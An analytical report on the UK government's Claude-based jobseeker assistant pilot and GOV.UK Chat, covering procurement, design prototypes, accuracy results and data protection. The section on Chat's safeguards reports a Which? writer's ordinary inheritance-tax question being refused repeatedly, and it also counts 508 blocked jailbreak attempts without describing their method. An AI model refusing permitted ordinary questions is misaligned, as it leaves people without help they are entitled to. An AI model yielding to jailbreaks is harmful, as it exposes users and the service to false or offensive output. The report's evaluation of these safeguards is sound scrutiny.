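Ministers have answered the complaint about fair access only in general terms. In a March 2026 answer recorded in Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan cited a commercial strategy meant to help government teams choose the most effective way to buy each AI tool, but he did not discuss unpaid pilots. In reply to a separate question that month about the total value of the government's AI contracts and the share that went to UK-based companies, Murray gave neither figure and pointed to the public databases of contracts, where an unpaid pilot may not appear.

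The £100 million competition is a more substantial response because it offers British companies an early public-sector customer, an opportunity that the assistant's tender effectively reserved for large AI developers. However, it doesn't reopen bidding for the assistant itself.

DSIT compares well with many other public buyers on competition. Good Law Project reported in November 2026 that public bodies had signed more than 280 AI contracts without any competition since Labour came to power in 2024, and another 42 with only limited competition. Together the contracts were worth over £500 million. The group is campaigning against the practice, but it acknowledged that the law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in its data, which came from the procurement intelligence firm Sell to State. The Cabinet Office did not explain to the group why so many deals were made without competition.

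DSIT advertised the contract for the assistant, though it could probably have given it to Anthropic directly. That counts in DSIT's favour, even if few companies could bid. Because it advertised the contract, DSIT must also have a record of who applied and how it scored them, which it could publish.

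## What the assistant is meant to do for a jobseeker

In January 2026, Anthropic listed five functions for the assistant: career advice, help with training, explanations of support, routing to services and memory between visits. These functions involve different amounts of work on the user's behalf. The system does the least when it only informs, for example by explaining a benefit rule. It does more when it recommends one option over another or routes someone to a service, and the most when it acts for the user, for example by submitting a form. Mistakes tend to be more serious when the system does more, because a jobseeker can check an explanation or ignore a suggestion, but somebody has to undo a wrongly submitted claim.

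Neither Anthropic nor DSIT explained in January how the system would do any of this. The nearest evidence comes from GOV.UK AI Studio, a GDS design team. Bartwicki's *Hello from GOV.UK AI Studio* describes the team as part of a "dedicated programme of work on citizen-facing agentic AI". The team has written about several prototypes, including one for career advice. Its posts don't mention Anthropic or the pilot, so the assistant may work differently.

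### How the promises changed

DSIT and Anthropic described the assistant in four ways over ten months:

| | First users | What it would do | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT notice, March 2025 | People aged 16 to 34 | Personalised information, routing, "action taking" and end-to-end support | Act |
| UK government press release, 16 August 2025 | Mainly young people choosing education, apprenticeships or careers | Career guidance, filling in forms, completing applications, booking appointments | Act |
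| DSIT tender, 18 August 2025 | People entering or re-entering the workforce | "Tailored guidance" within the GOV.UK app | Recommend |
| DSIT and Anthropic, January 2026 | Jobseekers | Career advice, help with training, explanations, routing and memory | Route |

The change in intended users affects the assistant's design. The tender includes people the first age range excluded, such as a 45-year-old who has lost a job. School leavers mostly need help choosing a career direction, while older people returning to work have past jobs and perhaps lapsed qualifications, and many receive benefits that a new wage would affect.

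DSIT's January announcement left out the earlier promises to fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. It also left out apprenticeships, the GOV.UK app, the possible national rollout from late 2027 and the August claim that an agent could deal with "dozens of different agencies and government officials at once". DSIT added a promise of "help to lock down a job", but its meaning is unclear. It could cover writing a CV, practising for interviews or searching vacancies, none of which either announcement mentioned.

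Jobseekers no longer had a public promise of an assistant that acts for them, but DSIT probably hadn't given up on one. Two weeks after the tender opened, techUK told its members that the system "takes action", and in January the UK government still included the assistant in a plan to use AI agents for national services. GDS was also exploring simple transactions for its separate chatbot, with Ukraine's Diia.AI as a model (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK has entered the chat*, 2025). In June 2026 Christine Bellamy, GDS's interim director general for digital products, said agents were where GDS had "the biggest work to do" but probably also the most potential (Trendall, 2026).

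### Explaining what support exists

To tell someone what help is available while they retrain, an assistant needs a few facts about the person and the current official guidance. A language model alone is a poor source for that guidance because the rules may have changed since its developers trained it. The usual solution, which GOV.UK Chat also uses, is to search official guidance first and give the model the relevant passages. Developers can also instruct the model to answer only from those passages.

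According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) by the Government Digital Service (GDS), Chat splits each page into coherent sections and keeps the headings, so a paragraph on eligibility stays attached to the benefit it describes. It searches by meaning instead of exact wording, so someone who types "I got laid off" should find a page about redundancy. GDS also reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each a weighting so that more current content ranks higher.

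The output is a short explanation with links. It can go wrong if the search misses the right page or the page itself is unclear. GDS warned departments that Chat "can only be as good as the content published on GOV.UK".

A correct general rule can also mislead someone whose case is an exception. In *Principles for using conversational and deterministic UI*, Newton-Dunn suggests handling this in two steps. In his example, a user has hurt a leg, can't work and is worried about money. The agent first replies that the user "might be eligible" for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. With the user's permission, it then asks for specific facts, such as whether they have a medical certificate, and offers "Yes" and "No" buttons. The software can check and save a button press much more easily than a rambling sentence.

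GDS has more experience with explaining support than with the assistant's other functions. Reusing Chat's search for the assistant would make sense, but neither GDS nor Anthropic has said that they did.

### Career advice

To give career advice, the assistant needs to know more about the user: their past jobs, qualifications, health, caring duties, how far they can travel and what they would hate doing. It also needs information about occupations. It then produces a shortlist of suitable work, with reasons and next steps.

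Rodger's *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys* describes a prototype in which AI Studio tried this. One part holds a conversation to find out what the user wants and what limits them. Another combines those answers with data from the National Careers Service (England's public careers service), the King's Trust (a youth charity) and O*NET, an American database of occupations. The team stored this data in a vector database, which represents each piece of text as a list of numbers so that software can find entries with similar meanings. The model uses the closest matches to write career descriptions and a step-by-step plan.

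AI Studio tested the prototype with people aged 16 to 24 and called the first signs very positive. One participant said "this gives me enough to go and try". That is encouraging, since careers guidance often fails to produce a next step, but the comment shows only that the plan felt useful. The participants were also younger than many of the tender's intended users, and their shorter work histories gave the system less to interpret.

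A recommendation is harder to check than an explanation because no official page contains the right answer. The model could write a persuasive plan for a job with no local vacancies. O*NET is probably a decent guide to what an accountant or electrician does, but a poor one to British qualifications and pay. There is also a practical limit on how many questions the assistant can ask, because a jobseeker who gives up partway through gets no advice. In *Exploring AI as a design material*, Kowalczyk asks when personalisation "requires too much input from the user".

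Neither Anthropic nor DSIT named the data behind the career advice they promised in January.

### Help with training

To suggest a real course, the system needs details of what the person has studied, where they live, when they are free and what they can afford. It also needs up-to-date course listings, which guidance pages can't provide.

The model needs a tool to find courses, such as a search function. It sends the function a subject, a postcode and perhaps "evenings only", and turns the results into a readable answer. If nothing comes back, the model might widen the travel distance and try again.

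A good answer about a course would give the start date, the cost, the entry requirements and a link to apply. The listing might be out of date, or the course might be full. Mistakes about funding are also likely, because the rules can depend on someone's age, income and earlier qualifications, and skills policy differs between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A search that fails for technical reasons can also look just like one that finds no courses. The software has to report to the model which of these happened, or the assistant may tell a jobseeker that there are no courses nearby when there are.

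Anthropic promised to "help people access training", which could mean finding a course, checking eligibility or applying for a place. Finding a course is the safest reading, because the company did not mention applications in its list.

### Directing people to the right service

Routing requires information about which services exist, whom each one serves and in what order people should use them. AI Studio gave a test agent this information as a knowledge graph, which Kowalczyk describes in *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users* as a big map of government services and the relationships between them. The team also instructed the agent to choose services based on what the user seemed to want, then ran many example scenarios to see which combinations of services made sense and where the agent made mistakes.

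Those tests produced some rules of thumb. The agent often has to ask a question before it can suggest anything. For example, it needs to know whether parents have registered a birth before it offers help with child benefits. Sometimes it should suggest an alternative, as when someone asks about council housing but would do better to apply for housing benefit. It should also stop once the user has what they came for, because people don't want an endless list of further tasks.

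The assistant could give a jobseeker a link or a phone number, or hand them over to the next service with a summary of the conversation so that they would not have to explain a difficult situation again. In December 2025 the Government Digital Service was working on ways to pass Chat users to departments' staff, services or AI agents, but described this as experimental. Anthropic promised that the assistant would "intelligently route" people according to their circumstances, but did not say whether this would involve more than a link.

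Bad routing sends people to services that can't help them. Trendall reports that Bellamy admitted GDS's websites already give users "a very siloed journey with lots and lots of dead ends". DWP has the same problem with employment support. *Building a modern employment service* (2026), a post on its jobs and careers blog, describes "too many doorways and forms" and sets out plans for one service combining employment, skills and health support.

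That new service is an obvious place for the assistant to send users, but the two may do much of the same work. techUK's *JCS Employment Support* lists career advice, career planning and skills gap analysis among the functions on which DWP wanted information from suppliers. Unless GDS and DWP agree on who does what, a jobseeker could get career advice from the assistant, then be referred to a second tool and have to start the same conversation again.

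### Keeping context between visits

A language model does not retain a conversation after it ends. To make the model seem to remember, the software around it saves either the whole conversation or short notes, such as "wants part-time work" or "has no car", and adds this to the text the model receives next time.

AI Studio's early design tool kept a "scratchpad" that recorded the user's goals and the current step in a task. Kowalczyk presents it as a way to keep track within a conversation, and it also let the designers check what the system was doing. Newton-Dunn shows a prototype account page for longer-lasting information, where users can see and change saved facts such as their employment and marital status.

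Memory supports all four levels, since good advice, routing and form-filling all depend on knowing someone's circumstances. But if the model misunderstands a remark and the software saves the misunderstanding, every later answer may rely on it. A correct note can also become outdated within a month. Users would have a fair chance of catching these problems if they could read the notes in plain language, but a much smaller one if they could only delete everything.

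Anthropic did not say how long the assistant would store what it remembers or how the promised user control would work. Data protection law limits what the system may keep.

### Acting for the user

The January list stops before this level, but GDS has tested ways to reach it. Kowalczyk's *Actions, skills and modes* describes an experiment with a "ReAct" agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting. AI Studio gave the agent single actions, such as checking whether someone is eligible for Carer's Allowance, and broader skills for handling a whole situation. It also proposed modes that change how the agent behaves. For example, someone planning for retirement might trigger a careful mode with extra checks.

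An agent that acts for a user needs the same information as an adviser, plus proof of the user's identity, permission for the specific action and access to the department's system. It should complete the transaction and produce a record of it. The worst failure is an action the user didn't want or didn't understand, and a general "yes, please help" at the start of a conversation does little to prevent this.

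Downs's *How might AI agents make work visible?* takes some ideas from watching Citizens Advice staff, who printed out plans and laid them on the table for people to question. In a digital version, each task would appear as a separate item, such as "update address". Before agreeing, the user could open it to see what it required and its consequences. Interviews with carers, teachers and charity workers led the team to a similar conclusion. Downs's *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems* says agents should keep planning separate from doing, so that people can explore an option without committing to it.

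All this is sensible design for a system that can book or submit things. But someone who has to inspect and approve every step saves less time than the August 2025 press release implied with the phrase "putting in a prompt and watching it do the work for them". That seems a reasonable trade-off when the form affects their income.

### An illustration: returning to work after caring

The following case is invented, and shows how the announced functions could fit together.

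Helen is 54 and lives in Leeds. She ran the payroll for a small company until six years ago, when she left to look after her father. He has just moved into a care home. Helen still receives Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone.

In the first conversation, Helen writes that she has been looking after her dad and needs a job, preferably part-time. The software sends Claude her message with standing instructions and some relevant guidance. Claude asks whether she is still caring for him. She says no, so Claude explains that she may no longer qualify for Carer's Allowance, that she must report the change, and that she could have to repay money she wasn't entitled to. It also links to the right page.

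Helen hadn't asked about benefits, and a search for part-time jobs wouldn't have turned up information about them. This is the best argument for a conversational assistant over a search box, but it holds only if the instructions or the guidance prompt the model to ask. If Claude had gone straight to job ideas, its answer might have looked good while Helen's debt grew.

The assistant asks Helen about her hours, travel and previous work, using buttons where it needs exact answers. It then suggests payroll and care work. Both suit her experience, but a system that gave too much weight to her last six years could push her towards care work, which often pays less. Helen chooses payroll, and the assistant finds a ten-week evening refresher course near her postcode that begins in three weeks. It tells her to check with the college whether she can get a free place, because it doesn't have enough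 information about her income to say.

Helen is nervous about explaining the gap in her CV, so the assistant refers her to an adviser at the National Careers Service, or at Careers Wales if she lives in Cardiff. In the simplest version, she gets a phone number and has to explain her situation again. In a better version, the assistant writes a short summary, Helen removes anything she considers private, and the adviser receives it before the call. Either version would count as the routing Anthropic has promised.

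When Helen returns a week later, the assistant loads its notes: payroll, part-time, evening course, no current income. She says the course was full, and the assistant starts looking for another without asking her to repeat everything. But she has also accepted three days a week in a shop. If the assistant relies on last week's note about her income, its advice on course fees and Universal Credit could be wrong. It should therefore ask whether anything has changed before using an old note to advise her about money.

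Helen then deletes the note about her father because she doesn't want the government's assistant to keep it. Anthropic promised this control, but if she forgot to report the change to her Carer's Allowance, the assistant no longer has the information to remind her.

Under the August 2025 plan, the assistant could also have filled in the form for reporting that change and booked the careers appointment, saving Helen perhaps half an hour. She would have needed to check the date on the form carefully, because a wrong one could leave her owing money.

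### Moving home and other life events

DSIT always intended the service to go beyond employment. In March 2025 it wanted the scaled-up service to reach "all user groups", and in August the UK government gave moving home as a possible later use. An agent could change the address on someone's digital driving licence, register them with a new GP and put them on the electoral roll in the right constituency. The January announcement still referred to "crucial life moments" but didn't name any that would follow employment. PublicTechnology understood the plan as an eventual suite of AI tools, which would be different from a single assistant that helps people throughout their lives.

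AI Studio also used moving home as a test case. If a user asks to update a driving licence, Kowalczyk writes, the agent could do that first and then offer related tasks. If the user has moved and isn't sure what to do, it could update the address across government and then list what remains, such as council tax. The team also mapped 11 tasks that follow a father's death, many of which can't begin until the family has registered the death. Some of the services in these tests don't exist yet across government, so the agent planned some journeys that nobody could complete.

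Making them possible would take a lot of work outside the assistant. Each department needs a way for software to send it a request, and the departments need to agree on how to identify the same person across their systems. GP practices and councils have their own systems too. According to the *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), the government completed a pilot of local services in the GOV.UK app in March 2026 and had opened a consultation on digital ID. Neither the pilot nor the consultation gives an agent permission to change someone's records.

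GDS has looked for a way to avoid designing for every service separately. Dale reports in *Are service typologies the key to scaling agentic AI systems* that the team sorted 75 digital services into eight types, including applications, registers, appointment bookers and payment services. An agent that can handle one appointment booker might handle others in much the same way. This could help with the conversation and the screens, but it won't help as much with the systems behind them, since two services that both take applications can still have different rules, data and security.

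Departments would also need to check what the agent was allowed to do. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing by a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, sets out three checks for any important request. The service verifies who runs the agent, confirms that the person's permission covers this exact action and hasn't expired, and then applies its own limits, such as asking the person again before anything irreversible. If the request passes, the service carries it out and issues a receipt so the person can see and challenge what happened. The briefing is mainly about private companies' agents, but a government agent could misread an instruction just as easily. Loosemore wrote in *Latest Agentic Score* (November 2026) that, to his knowledge, nobody senior in government had published a position on how public services should deal with agents acting for citizens.

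Sharing personal data takes agreements as well as technology. In a separate project for young people in one city region, Liverpool, the partners must put data-sharing agreements and privacy assessments in place before they use any personal information, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026). When someone moves home, several people may also share the new address, and an agent acting for one of them doesn't automatically have permission to act for the others.

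Sonia Patel, the government's interim chief technology officer, has warned that AI won't succeed if departments simply layer it onto "fragmented systems, inconsistent data and ageing infrastructure", as Trendall reported. Bellamy nevertheless saw a case for a government agent, because people might trust it more than a commercial one and GOV.UK can probably already identify them. She added that this was still "to be proved".

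Employment is a sensible place to start because an assistant can help jobseekers without changing any official record. Helen benefits if it asks her a good question and suggests a suitable course, even if she fills in every form herself, whereas someone moving home mostly needs the forms done. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in February 2026 that decisions to scale up AI pilots would depend on "measurable user benefits". A pilot that gave jobseekers excellent advice could meet that test for employment and still provide very little evidence that an agent could safely change an address across government.

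## GOV.UK Chat, the Claude-based system already in use

The jobseeker assistant had no published accuracy figure as of March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament. The closest system with published results is GOV.UK Chat, which GDS built and which runs on Claude. More than 10,000 people tried it before its public release. A jobseeker can already ask it how Universal Credit works or how to find an apprenticeship. But Chat's task is easier than the assistant's, because it only has to explain what is on GOV.UK's pages. Its results mainly show how well GDS can do one of the assistant's five functions, explaining what support exists.

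### How Chat answers a question

The Government Digital Service (GDS) transparency record *DSIT*, from October 2025, gives the most detailed technical description of GOV.UK Chat. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and some contain personal data that departments published for legal reasons. Before anyone asks a question, GDS excludes whole types of document likely to contain such data, which leaves about 100,000 pages. Software splits these into roughly 700,000 short passages, which Amazon's Titan model indexes by meaning. The index is updated whenever a department publishes or edits a page, so Chat can use a changed benefit rate without anyone retraining Claude.

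When someone types, "I've just lost my job. Can I get Universal Credit?", software first runs a fairly crude check for patterns that resemble phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the whole question and informs the user.

Claude then classifies the message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK guidance can answer, and picks a type of response from a fixed set. The Government Digital Service calls this "question routing" and also uses it to stop harmful or irrelevant questions. The Universal Credit question would go through. "Should I take the shop job or hold out for something better?" would count as a request for advice, so Chat would decline it and try to suggest another way forward. Claude is acting like an agent in a limited way here, because it chooses what happens next, but every choice leads to a reply on the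 screen.

Next, the software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question, and Claude uses them to draft an answer. GDS instructs Claude to use only these passages and ignore what it learned in training. A language model can't forget its training, so this instruction reduces the risk of invented rules but doesn't remove it. If GOV.UK covers only part of the question, Claude writes a partial answer that points to the most relevant guidance.

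Before the user sees the draft, a language model checks it for advice, personal data and problems of tone or quality. Chat withholds any answer that fails and shows the others with links to their source pages and a reminder to check them.

These checks can be frustrating. Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the consumer group Which?, asked Chat how to reduce the inheritance tax on an estate. Chat refused twice, and on the third attempt it displayed a message that the response did not meet its content guidelines. Flanagan rephrased the question and still got no answer. GDS would rather have Chat refuse than mislead people, which is reasonable for a government service, but someone with an ordinary question may not be able to tell whether Chat is being cautious or isn't working.

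### The move from OpenAI's models to Claude

GDS made the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. Chat initially ran on the technology behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Trendall, and PublicTechnology reported in January 2026 that it had moved to Claude. GDS had made the change by October 2025, when it tested a version in the GOV.UK app that used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that lets customers use other companies' models from within their own Amazon accounts. GDS told users in the privacy notice for the app test, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), that Anthropic had no access to their questions. Explaining the choice of model in reply to a comment on a March 2026 GDS post, Sam Dub, Chat's lead product manager, said that the team had tested several options, including open-source models, and wanted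 the most accurate answers it could get at an acceptable speed.

Anthropic supplied the model and, according to GDS's transparency record, also gave general advice and engineering support. GDS listed the type of procurement as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle" but didn't explain the term. It published the record on 7 October 2025, less than four weeks after the assistant's tender closed. So by about the time DSIT was judging the bids, GDS had worked with one likely bidder's engineers on a similar product. That was probably a bigger advantage for Anthropic than GDS's familiarity with Claude alone, though it doesn't show that the competition was unfair.

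### The two public pilots

GDS had already run a smaller experiment in 2023. It began with three internal phases and a test with a dozen users, then invited 1,000 people to a live trial, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, but the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Two much larger public pilots followed:

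| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| Intended users | People who rely on GOV.UK to run a business | iPhone users willing to install a test version of the app |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 in four weeks |
| Questions per user | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

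Neither pilot was aimed at jobseekers. GDS allowed for up to 2,000 people in the app pilot but got about a third of that, and they asked roughly one question a week each. The web pilot included more varied research. For example, GDS gave 99 people five timed tasks each and asked 15 others to keep a week-long diary of how they used Chat.

#### Accuracy

GDS's earliest benchmark for accuracy was 76%. By March 2026 the figure was 90% across all topics.

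Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers. They rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Answers that failed often addressed only part of the question. For example, a reply that correctly explained who can claim Universal Credit but ignored a question about savings could count as inaccurate.

This is a strict test, so the 90% figure may understate how well Chat performs. However, GDS did not report how many of the remaining 10% were incomplete and how many were wrong. The difference matters to someone using the answer to decide whether to leave a job.

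The automated tools included a language model that graded Chat's answers. GDS measured how many of the facts in an answer were correct, how many of the necessary facts it included, and whether it followed the guidance. This kind of grading is quick and cheap, but the grader may miss errors for the same reasons the model it grades made them. GDS did not report how often the experts and the automated tools disagreed, or how much each contributed to the 90%.

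The sample size is less of a concern. If the 90% comes from the 1,338 answers GDS reviewed in the app pilot, the sampling margin of error is less than two percentage points.

GDS credits the rise from 76% to both its data scientists and better models. It also improved the search, the instructions and the checks as Chat developed, so the rise shouldn't be attributed to Claude alone. GDS reported that Chat scores higher than widely used consumer AI assistants on questions about government, but didn't name the assistants or give their scores.

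#### Questions without an answer

Some users of the web version got no answer because of how they phrased a question. GDS responded by letting Chat ask for clarification, and Chat now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to questions Chat answered, then out of 100 questions it should be able to answer, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none.

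This leaves out the questions Chat isn't supposed to answer. GDS reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions, half of all the questions asked in the app pilot. It is unclear whether the other half were out of scope or GDS just didn't review them. Some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which Chat can't offer. That suggests some demand for a more personal service like the jobseeker assistant.

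#### Usefulness and speed

The evidence on what users thought is much weaker. GDS reported that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. These figures apparently come from the app pilot's 45 survey responses, since they match 33 and 29 people out of 45. With so few responses, the true share who found Chat useful could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 84%, even if respondents were typical of all 641 users. Satisfaction was also no higher than in 2023, although the users were different.

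The average answer took 10.7 seconds. According to GDS, users found this acceptable but were more satisfied when it simulated faster answers. To shorten the wait, GDS could display each answer while Claude is still writing it, as many commercial chatbots do. It would first have to redesign some of its safety checks, presumably because they run on the whole answer before the user sees any of it.

GDS's first headline finding was that Chat offers a faster way to get answers. According to the transparency record, Chat was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK in the earlier private test, but only comparable to using the site's search box. Its clearer advantage was combining information from several pages, which would help a jobseeker whose question involves both benefits and training.

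### Attempts to make Chat misbehave

During the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to "jailbreak" Chat, or trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, about one for every 52 questions. GDS reported that its safeguards stopped all of them. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that every attempt in the October 2025 pilot had failed, and that AISI and Anthropic had worked on the safeguards.

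A perfect record over 508 attempts is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the risk is zero. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here, 3/508 is about 0.6%, so the results are compatible with a system that would fail up to six times in every 1,000 attempts.

Even this limit applies only to attempts of the same kind. Many of the 508 may have come from curious users who tried something once or twice, and a determined attacker could do much better. Several attempts by one person aren't really independent either. GDS can also count only the attempts it recognises, and an attack clever enough to succeed might escape notice. AISI and the people who ran a separate IT security check both found Chat resilient overall, but warned that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail.

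A successful attempt could make Chat produce offensive or false text, which would embarrass the government, but Chat cannot change anyone's records. An agent that could submit a benefit claim would need much stronger evidence than this.

### The launch and the first errors

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made Chat available to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. GDS says more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the seven weeks between. Those people were only about 1.4% of the app's registered users at the time, but GDS had deliberately not promoted the tool. Users asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

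Before the release, AISI and other security experts carried out what GDS called "thorough safety checks", but GDS did not include the results in its launch post. GDS wrote that Chat was performing at the same level as in the recent pilot. National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* reported that this matched the 90% accuracy figure.

The government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, was more enthusiastic, describing Chat as "the most comprehensive government-built chat tool in the world" and citing research suggesting that it could answer up to half of callers' questions. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) describes this research as internal. The figure was an estimate of what Chat might do, and the government did not report any fall in calls.

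Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer, told The Times that some of Chat's tax answers were "misleading". In one exchange the newspaper reported, someone asked whether a rise in income from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect their tax-free childcare. According to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, Chat replied that they would still qualify because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them. In fact, people lose the entitlement when their expected adjusted net income (their income after certain deductions) goes above £100,000. Chat may have been right that someone on exactly £100,000 would still qualify, but its explanation was wrong, and a parent who believed it could lose the support by accepting a small bonus.

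The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, ran its own test that month. In LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), Laura Cumins reports both good and bad answers. Chat answered well when asked whether £5,000 of bank interest required a tax return. But it wrongly said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax, when the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value.

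In another of LITRG's questions, an imagined pensioner with a £33,000 pension asked whether they would have to repay the winter fuel payment. Chat answered "No". That is correct if the pension is the person's only income, but the £35,000 limit applies to their total taxable income. Chat then suggested checking the limit and linked to the right page, but someone in a hurry could easily stop reading before that.

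LITRG found that Chat's accuracy on tax was below GDS's 90% figure for all topics, but gave no percentage and stressed that its sample was much smaller. Neither LITRG nor Neidle chose questions at random, so their tests can't be used to estimate how often Chat is wrong, but they help show how it goes wrong. In both the childcare and the heating examples, the right answer depended on something the user hadn't mentioned, and Chat answered confidently without asking about it.

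When Flanagan, the Which? writer, asked about tax on rental income, Chat gave the main rules but did not mention Making Tax Digital, a new reporting system that affects many landlords. Chat explained the system in detail when Flanagan asked about it directly, but a landlord who had never heard of it wouldn't have known to ask. Jobseekers are likely to have the same difficulty, especially if they have never claimed a benefit.

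Little new evidence has appeared since. *GOV.UK app* (2026), a July post by the Government Digital Service (GDS), reported more than 600,000 downloads of the app but only "thousands" of Chat users. When a reader asked why the app had poor app store ratings, GDS replied that people wanted more personalisation and features that worked for them. In an August post, GDS still called Chat "experimental". Its next priority was to help people ask their first question, especially those with little experience of AI. Neither post included a new accuracy figure.

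Chat is also less accessible to people with an old phone or limited English, who will include some of the jobseekers who most need help. It has so far been available only in the app, which needs an iPhone with iOS 16 or a phone with Android 10, according to Computer Weekly. GDS planned to start testing ways to put it on the GOV.UK website later in 2026. Chat has no translation feature because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate, Which? reported.

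### Why the assistant is harder to get right

Anthropic promised that the assistant would give "tailored advice". Chat's software screens out requests for advice and checks each draft answer for advice. GDS therefore can't turn Chat into the assistant just by giving it more data, because two of its main safety features would block the assistant's main purpose. GDS would need new checks that can tell good advice from bad, which is much harder than detecting advice.

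The two tools also treat personal information somewhat differently. The jobseeker assistant would have to seek out personal details and remember them, because its advice would depend on them. GDS wrote at the launch that Chat filters out any personal information people provide, but the first check, as GDS described it in October 2025, looks only for common formats such as phone numbers. Which? found that users can include their salary, and a sentence like "I'm 54 and I've been caring for my dad" would probably get through as well. Chat can use such details to interpret later questions in the same conversation, and the tested version let users return to old conversations. It could not see anything people had told other government services, such as through their Universal Credit account.

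Accuracy is also harder to measure for career advice, because there is no official page to compare it with and two experienced advisers might disagree. GDS could still check the facts within the advice, such as the length of a course, but it would need another way to judge whether the suggestion was good.

Advice also involves more steps, and mistakes add up. Consider Helen, the invented carer from Leeds who wants to return to work. To help her, the assistant has to:

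1. understand that she has stopped caring for her father and wants part-time work
2. find the right rule about Carer's Allowance
3. suggest an occupation that suits her
4. find a course for that occupation that is really running
5. direct her to the careers service for the part of the UK where she lives.

Suppose that each step goes right 90% of the time and that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five go right is then:

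0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So a system that looks quite reliable at each step would make at least one mistake for about 41 of every 100 people like Helen. To get everything right for 90 of them, it would need to be about 98% reliable at each step.

The 59% is an illustration, and the real figure could be quite different. It could be higher because Chat's 90% is for whole answers, which already take several steps to produce. If routing, searching, drafting and checking were equally reliable and independent, each would have to succeed about 97% of the time to give 90% overall. Five steps that reliable would all succeed about 88% of the time. But suggesting a career is probably harder than anything Chat does, so some of the assistant's steps could be well below 90%.

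Mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because a confusing first message might spoil several steps at once. If each step is still right 90% of the time, clustering the mistakes in fewer conversations leaves more conversations without any. The chance of getting all five steps right could be as low as 50%, if no two mistakes ever happened in the same conversation, or as high as 90%, if the mistakes always happened together.

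Helen could also correct the assistant if it misunderstood her, and the software could check that a course exists before mentioning it. A newer model might make fewer mistakes. GDS tested Chat in the app with a model from May 2025, and has built the system so that it can switch to newer ones.

Finally, some mistakes matter much more than others. Helen would only waste a phone call on a course that turned out to be full, but a missed benefit rule could leave her in debt.

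## Personal data, memory and responsibility for wrong advice

Anthropic promised that users would have "full control" over their personal data, including the assistant's memory, and could opt out at any time. These promises could give users more than the law does. The company also promised to handle personal information in line with UK data protection law, but this adds little because the law already applies.

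### What a jobseeker might disclose

Good careers advice depends on facts that many people would hesitate to tell a stranger. A jobseeker is likely to mention:

- health conditions and disabilities, including any that ended their last job
- children, pregnancy and relatives they look after
- benefits, savings, rent and debts
- past jobs and pay, and why they left
- a criminal conviction, or limits on their right to work in the UK.

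The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Criminal convictions have their own rules. Benefit status often reveals special category data, though it is not special category data itself. Someone who says they get Personal Independence Payment has disclosed a disability or health condition. When Helen, the invented carer, mentions her Carer's Allowance, she discloses something about the health of her father, who has never used the assistant.

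The assistant could also infer sensitive facts that users never typed. If someone asks for a desk job near a hospital with Tuesdays free, a language model can guess that they are having regular treatment there. The ICO lists unintended inference among the risks of agentic AI, along with the concentration of personal information in one system. The Jobcentre, the GP and the college each know part of Helen's situation at the moment, but the assistant's notes could contain all of it.

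### Control over memory, and opting out

GOV.UK Chat shows how limited users' control over their data can be. According to the Government Digital Service (GDS) privacy notice of October 2025, users could clear their conversation history from their device at any time, but the data stayed on the servers for 12 months. Users had to contact the GDS privacy team to have statistics about their use of the test version deleted.

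Full control over what the assistant remembers should mean that deleting a fact removes it from more than the screen. An agent with memory may keep the same fact in the conversation, a saved note, technical logs and the data GDS uses for analysis. If Helen deletes the note about her father but the software still loads last week's conversation, the assistant still has the information. Other notes, such as "wants part-time work because of dad", may also depend on the deleted one.

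Correcting saved data matters as much as deleting it, because a saved mistake can make later answers worse, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) also warns. People have a legal right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but they can only use that right if they can see what the system has stored.

GDS has a good reason to keep some records, though. If the assistant gives bad advice, the conversation is the evidence, and a jobseeker who deletes it may be unable to show what the assistant said. GDS could let people download a copy, and could keep its own for a fixed period where the assistant can't read it. That would be a sensible compromise, but it isn't quite "full control", and users should know about it in advance.

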